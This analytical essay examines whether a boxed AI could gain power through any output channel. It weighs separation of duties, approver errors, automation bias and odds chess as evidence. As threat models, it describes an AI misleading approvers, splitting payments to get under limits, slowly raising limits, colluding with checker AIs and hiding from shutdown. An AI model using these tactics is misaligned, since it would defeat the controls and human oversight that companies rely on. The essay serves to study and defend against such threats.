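Unpredictability is most damaging to a plan in which the system acts once and every later event must follow as predicted. If each of 20 steps goes as expected 80% of the time and nobody can make corrections, the whole plan succeeds about 1.2% of the time. A system that is allowed to send only one report, and never learns what happened, can't expect to bring about a particular change of government ten years later. Extra intelligence would improve its chances mainly at the early steps.

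Social unpredictability is much less of a problem for short plans. Yudkowsky's protein example depends on chemistry and on one helper's behaviour over a few days or weeks. That plan may fail because of the chemistry, but probably not because society is unpredictable. The version of his argument in which the reader never replies also holds if the reader acts the same afternoon, for instance by connecting the system to the network. The system can then see what happens and adjust its plan.

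Plans that depend on averages can also work when individual events are unpredictable. No one can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but that month will almost certainly be warmer than January. Similarly, a fraudster who writes to 100,000 people doesn't need to know which of them will answer.

The unpredictability of societies is weakest as an argument against plans that accumulate power slowly, with regular feedback. A widely used assistant that sees the results of its advice every day, and can try again the next day, needs very little foresight. Its opponents could stop it if they noticed in time, but they face the same uncertain future and can't count on foreseeing where ten years of helpful recommendations will lead. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's effects in general are hard to foresee, and recommend building institutions that can respond quickly to harms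 nobody predicted. For a company, that could mean keeping enough trained staff to run the business for a month without its AI, and testing this once a year.

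## Separation of duties and approval by several people

A company that can't foresee where its AI system's advice will lead can still limit what any one person can do with that advice. *Separation of duties* is a rule that no one can complete a sensitive action alone. If the employee who uses the system can request a payment but not release it, a system that has completely persuaded her still can't spend the company's money. It also has to persuade someone who can release the payment, and the employee may be the only person it talks to.

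### From the cash box to the missile silo

Separation of duties comes from accounting, where the person who handles the cash should not also keep the books. A cashier who does both can take £100 and alter the record to match. If a colleague keeps the books, the cash and the record won't match, and the cashier can't hide the theft without the colleague's help.

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included the same idea, which they called *separation of privilege*, among eight principles for designing secure computer systems. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because different people or programs can hold the keys, and one mistake, lie or dishonest employee can't open it. The principle covers people who have been fooled as well as people who are corrupt, and an AI adviser is more likely to fool people than corrupt them.

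In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson turned bookkeepers' practice into a formal model for protecting the *integrity* of records, meaning that records stay correct and change only in authorised ways. Under the model, people can change important records only by running approved programs, and the computer keeps a list of who may run which program on which records. Whoever approves a program may not run it. When a company buys something, different people order the goods, record their arrival, record the invoice and authorise the payment, which should go out only if the earlier records agree. Clark and Wilson accepted that this separation fails if those people conspire. They suggested picking the people at random, so that conspirators could not count on working together.

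The US armed forces apply a two-person rule to nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with one, and each of the two people must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. But the officers check only that the order is genuine. The president can give that order without anyone else's consent, so an adviser who misled the president would not need to mislead the officers.

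### One payment and four people

Suppose the company is about to pay £400,000 to a new supplier. The employee requests the payment, a finance manager approves it, a clerk sends the money, and an auditor later checks a sample of payments. The AI system advises only one of these four people.

| Whom the system advises | What it could achieve | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | A request for something useless or overpriced | A manager who approves it |
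| Manager | Approval of a bad request, or refusal of a good one | Somebody to make the bad request |
| Clerk | Money sent to the wrong account | A genuine payment to divert, and no check of the account number |
| Auditor | A loss that stays hidden | Somebody else to cause the loss |

The employee is probably the best person for the system to influence, because she starts the process. It can suggest the supplier, write the justification and choose a busy week to send it. The manager never talks to the system, but he reads its arguments in her request, backed by a colleague who sincerely believes them. He can still call the supplier or ask for a second quote. Even if he approves, the money goes to the supplier, so the system gains only if the supplier does something for it in return.

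The system might also try to avoid the manager. If the employee may approve invoices of up to £5,000 herself, the system could split £400,000 into 80 invoices. The company can prevent this by limiting the total she may pay each supplier as well as the size of each invoice.

All this assumes the system advises only one person. If a company buys one assistant for everybody, the same system may draft the request, summarise it for the manager, fill in the clerk's form and choose the auditor's sample.

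### The arithmetic of three approvers

Suppose large payments need three approvers, and each approver wrongly approves 10% of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all three approve a bad request is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

Suppose instead that in 20% of cases the three share one source of error, such as the same misleading summary, so that the request fools all of them or none. The chance of fooling all three is then (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.8 × 0.001), or about 2%. That is 21 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cases. Adding more approvers hardly helps:

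| Approvers | All fooled, if errors are independent | All fooled, if 20% of cases share an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

Adding approvers never brings the figure in the last column below 2%, but halving the share of cases in which the approvers all make the same error would lower the figure for three approvers to about 1.1%.

Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With the shared error, 48 attempts give the same chance. But most attempts end in refusal, which can arouse suspicion. If one refusal in 50 leads to an investigation that ends the attempts, a system that keeps trying has about a 5% chance of succeeding before anyone catches it with independent approvers,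 and a 52% chance with the shared error.

Approvers can also fail together without sharing a source, because some requests are harder to judge than others. Suppose half of all bad requests are crude and fool nobody, while the other half fool each of three approvers 20% of the time. Each approver still wrongly approves 10% of bad requests, but all three wrongly approve 0.4% of them, compared with 0.1% if their errors were independent. A capable system would send only the harder requests, and 0.8% of those would get through.

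### What makes approvers fail together

In February 2025 thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, although at least three people had to approve the transfer. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the attackers had altered what the signers saw, so the signers unknowingly authorised the theft. A fourth signer looking at the same false display would have added no protection. The signers could have checked the transaction's full details on a separate hardware device, but *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that they approved it without doing so.

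Approvers can all make the same mistake even when there is no attacker. In August 2020, Citigroup meant to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them about $900 million. Three people had reviewed the payment, and a federal judge later found that all three had the same mistaken belief about which settings in the bank's software would keep the rest of the money from going out. Citigroup took two years to win a ruling that it could recover about $500 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022).

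A later check may succeed where earlier ones failed. In April 2024 two Citigroup employees missed an entry that credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) reports that a third employee caught the error 90 minutes after it went through, and no money left the bank.

An AI system that briefs every approver could mislead all of them, either deliberately or by mistake. Approvers may also check less carefully when they know that others will look. If three approvers each independently miss half of the bad requests for this reason, 12.5% of bad requests will get past all three. That is worse than having a single careful approver who misses 10%.

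#### Deference to automated advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that this bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

In an aviation study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person helps by comparing two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely as individuals to follow automated instructions that contradicted their other information, and just as likely to miss problems that the automation failed to report. If crew members had caught errors independently, the crews should have done better. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second, so it may not help reviewers notice when an AI leaves something out of a report.

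Expertise only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. At those rates, three very experienced readers working separately would all be wrong about 0.6% of the time after seeing a correct suggestion, and 16% of the time after seeing the same wrong one.

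Bad advice can also make people more confident. In experiments by the Wharton School researchers Shaw and Nave, people could consult a chatbot while answering questions. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people answered about 46% of questions correctly on their own, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed about 80% of its wrong answers, and access to it raised their confidence even when it was wrong. The researchers call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people accept an AI's answers uncritically in place of their own reasoning (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). An approver who feels confident because of bad advice has little reason to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

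Working conditions also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), AI advice influenced pathologists more when they were under time pressure. A typical approval queue has both problems, since the approver is in a hurry and has to explain a refusal but not an approval.

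Other evidence is more encouraging. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. Where experts did something like their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, a classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. The doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments, although the comparison doesn't show how they would have responded to a deliberately misleading one. A finance manager who reviews three large payments a week probably resembles these doctors, but one who has to approve 60 a day may behave more like the online workers.

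The company can make its approvers' errors more independent by having each approver read the original contract and record a verdict before opening the AI's summary. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on an AI when they have to decide before they see its recommendation. The same research review notes that an AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone.

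### Collusion in workplace fraud

People also get past separation of duties by working together. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, analyses 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for:

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

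ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can bypass more controls. Larger frauds may also need more people. The sample can't show how often separation of duties fails, because it includes only frauds that happened and were investigated. It leaves out thefts that an employee abandoned because a second signature was necessary. The accomplices also included suppliers and customers, who have no part in the company's internal approvals.

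Investigators blamed a lack of controls for 33% of fraud cases and an override of existing controls for another 19%. Owners and executives, who can often override controls, committed only 16% of the frauds, but the median loss they caused was $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. A power-seeking system would therefore gain much more from advising an executive than from advising a clerk.

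Unlike a human conspirator, a system that fools three approvers doesn't have to find people willing to commit a crime, pay them a share or worry that one will confess. But people who don't know they are helping have no reason to hide anything. They will show an auditor every message they received, and may mention something odd to a colleague. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in the sample, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Frauds lasted a median of 8 months in organisations that carried out surprise audits and 16 months in those that didn't, though the organisations that did may also be more careful in other ways.

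### When the approvers are AI systems

A company that finds three human approvers too slow may replace two of them with AI systems, which can read every attached document. If both are copies of the model that wrote the request, they are likely to share its mistakes. Models from different developers should share fewer of them.

Yudkowsky thinks that even this won't help if the AIs are capable enough. In item 35 of his essay for MIRI, he argues that AIs with different goals could coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, so that any group of them could behave as a single agent. He imagines one AI that designs molecular machinery and has the hidden goal of filling the universe with staples, and another that checks the design and has the hidden goal of filling it with paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. The two don't need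 to communicate, provided that the checker can verify the commitment. In a simpler version, the designer hides in its design the code for a new superintelligence that will visibly divide the universe between them.

Clark and Wilson's random selection wouldn't prevent this, because the designer makes the same offer to every possible checker. Yudkowsky says the bargain excludes minds of human level, so human approvers can't join it. But they can block it only if they understand the design well enough to see what is wrong.

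The argument is a good reason not to rely on AI checkers alone for an output that could decide humanity's future. It is weaker for the £400,000 payment. The bargain needs a prize large enough to share and an output complicated enough to deliver it, and a form with a supplier's name, an amount and an account number offers very little of either. The thought experiment also doesn't establish how capable the systems must be to verify each other's commitments. Two checkers well below that level can still make the same mistake without colluding.

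### Setting the agenda and moving the limits

Approval rules work best on actions that the company can name in advance and recognise when they happen, such as a payment above £50,000, a new administrator's account or a connection to the network. A system with much real authority over one employee still controls only one of the approvals these actions need. The company can't treat every decision this way, because three approvers couldn't carefully check 200 proposals a day.

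Even careful approvers have little protection against whoever writes the proposals. Suppose three managers all think that the company should spend £100,000 on AI next year, but the budget will stay at £40,000 if they reject the proposal in front of them. They will accept £159,000, because it is closer to £100,000 than £40,000 is, so a system that drafts the proposal can get almost £160,000. It can do this without deceiving anyone, and adding more managers with the same opinion wouldn't change the result. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this power in 1978, in work on public spending votes. The managers can remove it by amending the figure to £100,000. Omissions are harder to correct, because a supplier that the system leaves off the shortlist never comes to the managers for approval.

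Slow changes can also get past many approvers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights and judged it acceptable, and each safe return made further damage easier to accept. Several levels of formal review approved the launches. Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*. Nobody planned it, but an AI system could deliberately create a similar process by recommending small steps. If the company raised the employee's £5,000 limit by 10% every quarter, it would reach about £33,600 in five years, and no increase would look alarming to people who compared each new limit only with the previous one.

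The company could require approvers to compare each change with the limit from five years ago, and let every increase expire unless they renew it. It also needs to protect the approval rules, perhaps by requiring more signatures to remove an approver than to make a payment. Otherwise the system could recommend removing the third approver to save time, on the true grounds that she hasn't refused anything in two years.

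## Whether the argument assumes a near-omnipotent intelligence

Defenders of the any-channel argument can answer each practical obstacle by supposing a more capable system. Such a system would win over a third approver who could refuse a payment, hide an account that a bank could freeze, and manage without forecasting an election ten years away, which nobody can do. Critics suspect that an argument that can be defended this way against any objection doesn't apply to any machine that people could build.

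### A level defined by success

Suppose the employee refuses the boxed system's request for a login, and a defender of the argument says the system wasn't capable enough. The company then installs a model that scores far higher on every test, and she refuses that one too. The defender can give the same answer however many models she refuses. If "sufficiently capable" only means "capable of getting the login", the claim is true by definition and doesn't help the company identify which systems to worry about.

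The claim that some level of capability is enough to gain power through any output channel is hard to test. No number of failures can refute it, because a more capable AI might still succeed. A success would confirm it, but if that success were a takeover, the confirmation would come too late to be useful.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, make a broader version of this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They call the method of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "more theology than science" because it builds theories about idealised, ultrapowerful beings on long chains of abstract reasoning. They want predictions about the weaker systems that come first, and agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from an actual superintelligence. Their main target is the book's account of what AIs will want, but the complaint applies at least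 as well to leaving an AI's level of capability unspecified.

A claim of this form can still be true and important. "A large enough lump of uranium-235 will explode" was equally vague until 1940, when the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated that about 600 grams would be enough. The real figure for a bare sphere is roughly 50 kilograms, but other people could correct the estimate because it was based on measurable properties of uranium. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for the any-channel argument, even an inaccurate one.

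The missing measurements could come from weaker systems. Barnett and colleagues point out a wide range between having no power and being able to take over the world. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to switch off but couldn't defeat humanity. They expect AIs to pass through this middle range, where people can observe problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with an analogy to enslaved dragons, which will roast their owners once they are fully grown, however slowly they grew. This is a reason to worry that a system might hide its aims or abilities until it was strong enough, but we still need an estimate of how strong that is.

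### What Yudkowsky rules out

Yudkowsky rejects the charge that he thinks a superintelligence could do anything. In a dialogue he drafted for the book in 2024 and later discarded, two quiz-show contestants guess whether a superintelligence could perform various feats. Soberskeptic keeps calling things impossible, while Oldhand, who knows about computer security, is usually right.

Oldhand rules out one feat, crossing astronomical distances much faster than light. He cites physics, and adds that if anyone could travel that fast, aliens would probably have filled the universe before humans appeared. Several readers objected that intelligent life might be extremely rare, in which case an empty sky is weak evidence about how fast anyone can travel. The argument from physics is stronger, and either way Yudkowsky has named something he thinks no amount of intelligence can achieve.

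This answers the charge of literal omnipotence but does not weaken the any-channel argument, because an AI would not need to travel faster than light to take over the Earth. Critics want to know whether he would accept any limit on the AI's abilities that could protect a company or a government from it.

He comes closer to one in item 36 of his essay for MIRI, where he concedes that tic-tac-toe is such a small game that further intelligence is useless against a careful player. He contrasts it with the human mind, a very complicated domain that people understand poorly. He thinks people should expect to lose in that domain to "magic", meaning a strategy they could watch from start to finish without understanding why it worked.

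This concession also implies that the advantage of intelligence should grow with the complexity of the contest and with the weaker side's ignorance of it. A company could apply that principle by narrowing the employee's job. If she may only match invoice numbers against a list of orders, her job is fairly close to tic-tac-toe, which it wouldn't be if she could discuss anything with the system for as long as she liked.

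Complexity doesn't always favour the cleverer side, though. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggests that a superintelligence might have little advantage over people at tasks so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, or so hard that neither can do them well. It puts some predictions about the human brain in the second group, because chaos limits how far ahead anyone can make them. If so, the system might sometimes be unable to predict how the employee would react to a message, though it could still send one and watch what she did.

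### From circuits to people

The other quiz questions are about things that sound impossible and have already happened. One is whether a superintelligence could read a device's secret encryption key by filming its power light, which human researchers have done. They pointed an iPhone at the light on a pair of speakers that shared a USB hub with a charging Samsung phone, and recovered a 378-bit key from the Samsung. Encryption draws slightly varying amounts of power, which makes the speakers' light flicker. A phone camera can record these changes much faster than its 60 frames a second because it scans each image line by line.

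An attack called Rowhammer can get around a mathematical proof that a program never writes to a certain part of memory. Reading some memory cells rapidly enough disturbs the electrical charge in their neighbours and changes what they store, which the proof assumes can't happen. Researchers have also made a computer send radio signals to a nearby mobile phone just by accessing its memory in certain patterns, which confirms Bostrom's worry about signals from a machine's circuits.

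These are good reasons to distrust anyone who calls something impossible because they can't think of a way to do it. But Yudkowsky chose each feat because somebody had already managed it, and his list leaves out whatever security researchers tried without success. Even Oldhand gives the power-light attack only a 10% chance of working on a randomly chosen device. The camera also had to record for about an hour while the phone kept using its key. The radio signal reached only a phone that the researchers had modified to receive it, so a boxed system that sent such a signal would need an accomplice outside before it had any way to recruit one.

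Yudkowsky then moves from circuits to minds. Oldhand lists conditions that a secure mind would have to meet, such as never accepting an invalid argument and never sharing a systematic error with other minds. Human brains meet none of them. When Soberskeptic answers that he can always say no, Oldhand replies that a superintelligence might have wanted him to feel this confident, since a man who thinks he is immune will keep talking.

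The second half of the reply is a good argument for keeping conversations short. But an attacker can't necessarily control an insecure system. Crashing a program is usually much easier than making it run the attacker's instructions. The phenomena in Yudkowsky's item 36, including optical illusions, mania and psychosis, show that brains can malfunction, but most are closer to crashes. The boxed system needs the employee to connect a particular cable and otherwise behave normally enough that her colleagues don't intervene.

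Hardware attackers can also practise. The researchers could buy the same model of phone and test their method as often as they liked, whereas the system can try its messages on only one employee, who remembers the failed attempts. A public chatbot is in a better position because it can try similar messages on millions of people.

The comparison works better for institutions. Rowhammer succeeds because the proof describes an idealised chip, and rules about approvals describe an idealised office. Bybit's rules depended on the assumption that signers could see the real transaction. A clever outsider may well find more such assumptions. People can change the rule once they discover the trick, so the outsider has to gain enough before they do.

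The quiz ends with the AI-box games, the only human feat on its list whose method remains secret. Given all its examples, a sceptic might reasonably go from 1% to 10% confidence that some strange attack through text would work. But the examples don't justify Yudkowsky's confidence in item 2, where he writes that a system with enough cognitive power "will not find it difficult".

### Authority and trust

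The word "intelligence" can be circular in the same way as "sufficiently capable". In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls that, when asked to define intelligence, he called it the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. He then realised that this definition made Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the people who have the most of it, such as physicists, clearly aren't the most powerful.

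The any-channel argument is trivially true on the first definition, because a very intelligent system is by definition one that gets what it wants. The argument could be false on the second definition, and Patel gives reasons to doubt it. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he heads as legitimate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

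Patel accepts that an AI could have a politician's drives and skills. He doubts that training models to write code produces them, so a system might be superhuman at science and engineering without being especially good at gaining power.

But an intelligent actor can earn authority. Stalin had less of it in 1922, when he became general secretary of the Communist Party. His rivals regarded the post as largely administrative, but he used its control over appointments to fill the party with supporters. This took skill and several years, and it depended on the party having given him the post. The boxed system could also earn trust by giving good advice, but the employee's trust in its advice about suppliers wouldn't give it authority over anyone else.

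The AI could also rely on people who already have authority. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky suggests that AIs could recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy property. Because humans would officially own everything, the authorities might find it very hard to tell what was going on. Recruiting allies is faster than earning authority, but they can confess or change sides, and the AI gains only the authority they have.

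One reader of Patel's essay objected that the division between physicists and politicians exists among people and might not apply to AI. A single AI might understand physics as well as the best physicist and people as well as a successful politician, and run as thousands of cooperating copies. This is a fair reply to the point about physicists, but it leaves open how the copies would gain anyone's trust, and the reader himself adds that such systems must be "given the opportunity".

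### Several hundred million ordinary workers

Karnofsky's essay is the most careful attempt to make the argument without assuming a near-omnipotent system. He briefly recounts the usual story about superintelligence, but instead assumes an AI that can only do what a skilled person working remotely could do. He also sets aside why AIs might turn against people and asks what would happen if they did so together.

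His argument relies on the number of copies that could be run. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Using a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system (in about 2036, in his example) could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run on fewer.

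Some people ask how AIs could be dangerous without bodies. He replies that everyone would worry if hundreds of millions of skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He expects that AIs could find somewhere safe from shutdown, perhaps by faking normal activity on a company's own servers.

The steps are familiar from human wars, businesses and crimes, and none of them needs magic. But Cold Takes avoids assuming a superhuman mind only by assuming extremely wide access. In its main scenario, people put AIs to work throughout the economy, possibly in charge of robots and weapons. The visitors from another planet have access to the whole internet.

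The same population would lose most of its advantage if it could act only through the employee's screen. If she reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, she gets through 120,000 words daily, which is about one word from each of the 300 million copies every seven years. The copies can still divide up the work of deciding what to show her, so they add thinking but no output. Karnofsky's numbers don't help to answer the original question of whether that thinking would find words that win her over.

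He considers a world in which people create few AIs, and thinks it might be even more dangerous, because a single system could copy itself without much competition for servers. But it would first need access to those servers. His argument therefore supports a different claim from the any-channel argument, namely that AIs with ordinary human abilities could become overwhelmingly powerful if people gave enough of them enough to do. This may be the more important claim when people are connecting AI agents to so many systems. It also implies that limits on access work, at least against systems of human ability.

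### Chess without a queen

Chess allows a cleaner test of how far skill can make up for a bad starting position, because a player's strength is known from other games. A player rated 200 points above an opponent, for example, should score about 76%. In *odds chess*, the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces.

Some handicaps are too large for any level of skill to overcome. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* imagines a superintelligence playing chess with only its king and pawns against a casual player with a full set, who easily beats it. However, people have been poor judges of how large a handicap must be to make winning impossible. According to *Search-contempt* (2025), before 2023 even the best chess programs couldn't consistently win with a handicap against players rated above 2000, roughly strong club level.

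Volunteers who develop the free chess program Leela Chess Zero have since trained versions of it to play at odds. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs them on his home computers, reported several of the results below in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* and in the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. The queen-for-knight games, in which the program starts without its queen and its opponent starts without a knight, come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

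| Program's handicap | Opponent | Time for each player | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | A few minutes | 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen for knight | Felix Xie, international master | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 32–25 |
| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |
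| Queen | Hikaru Nakamura | About a minute | Drawn match |
| Queen | Levy Rozman, international master | 5 minutes, plus 3 seconds a move | 2–3 |

Nakamura is one of the best fast players in the world. Kaufman had offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead of the program over 30 games at queen-for-knight odds. In the first 300 games, at three minutes each, the program scored over 86%, so he allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Xiong won the prize, and Xiong had a losing record on his first day.

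People did much better with more time. In November 2025, players in Jerusalem played the program at rook odds with 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and prize money for wins and draws. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 18 wins for the program, 8 draws and 5 losses, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. In fast games at the same odds, the program had done about as well against grandmasters rated around 2700. Kaufman estimates that the extra time was worth about 600 rating points, a gap at which the stronger player should score 97%. This is a reason for the boxed system's owners to give the employee at least a night to make a decision.

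Even with that much time, nobody in Jerusalem won at rook odds with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by another chess program, and some people lost with more than 90%. The program's wins seldom depended on a gross blunder. It kept the position complicated until its opponent's small errors added up, roughly as Yudkowsky's principle about complex domains predicts.

These results took more than calculating power. *Search-contempt* describes how earlier versions played better at odds as they examined more positions, until they began to play like ordinary chess programs. Those are weaker at odds because they assume that the opponent will find the best reply, and against perfect play a missing queen is hopeless. Kaufman explains that the queen-odds version has to assume a rather weak opponent, which sometimes leads it to blunder. A new search method then added 150 points against human players.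 More capability of the wrong kind can therefore make a handicapped player worse, and a good model of the opponent's mistakes helps a great deal. A boxed system trying to persuade the employee would need such a model of her.

#### What the chessboard leaves out

In *there is no hard takeoff* (geohot, 2023), the programmer George Hotz observes that the rules of Go are fixed and don't include computers. A program can master the game by playing against itself because everything that matters is on the board. The real world contains other computers, which act on their own, and any plan has to take them into account.

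The same is true of odds chess. Kaufman's prize was not open to anyone suspected of using another program, although a player who was a queen ahead would almost certainly have won with one. If a company suspected its AI system, it would immediately turn to other AI systems for help. It could also change the rules for the system partway through, or stop using it.

Leela Chess Zero reports that people found it fairly easy to draw at queen-for-knight odds by repeating moves, but draws didn't help them win the prize. For a gatekeeper, though, a draw is a good result, because if the employee does nothing and the system stays where it is, the company has lost only some useful advice.

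Other differences favour the AI. A chess player knows that a game is being played, who the opponent is and which pieces are missing. The employee may not realise that she has an opponent, and a real system might acquire new resources along the way. Chess shows that great skill can overcome a surprisingly large disadvantage, but because of these differences we can't use it to estimate how large a disadvantage it is to have only one text channel.

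### A claim with numbers in it

Odds chess suggests a way to make the any-channel argument testable. Kaufman estimates the rating a person needs to score 50% against the program at each handicap. In a slow game, it is about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds. Even games measure the program's strength separately, so the claim that a stronger program does well at odds isn't true by definition.

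A similar claim about AI would be that a system that scores k on tests unrelated to persuasion or hacking, and can communicate only through channel c, will obtain a specified kind of access within a month in at least half of trials. The staff would know that the system might want access, have good reasons to refuse, and have help from another AI of the same generation. Researchers could run the trials in a mock company whose network holds nothing of value, and repeat them with each new model and with several channels, such as free conversation, 100 words a day and ten words a day.

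Suppose models reach 50% success in free conversation at a score of 120, with 100 words a day at 140, and with ten words a day at 160. Each tighter limit would then give the company another 20 points of safety, which it could compare with how quickly new models improve. Defenders of the weaker reading, on which every channel has its own dangerous level, should expect this pattern. On the stronger reading, a single level should be enough for all channels, so each further limit should add less safety, until it adds almost none. If success at ten words a day stayed near zero through many generations while scores on everything else rose, that would be evidence against both readings for channels that narrow.

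Defenders would have to name their figures before the trials, and the researchers would need some assurance that the models were really trying. The researchers would also have to choose the access carefully. A system that gains a login in a mock company has shown growing influence only if the login helps it gain something else. The trials should therefore continue after the first success, with the staff free to investigate and revoke the login.
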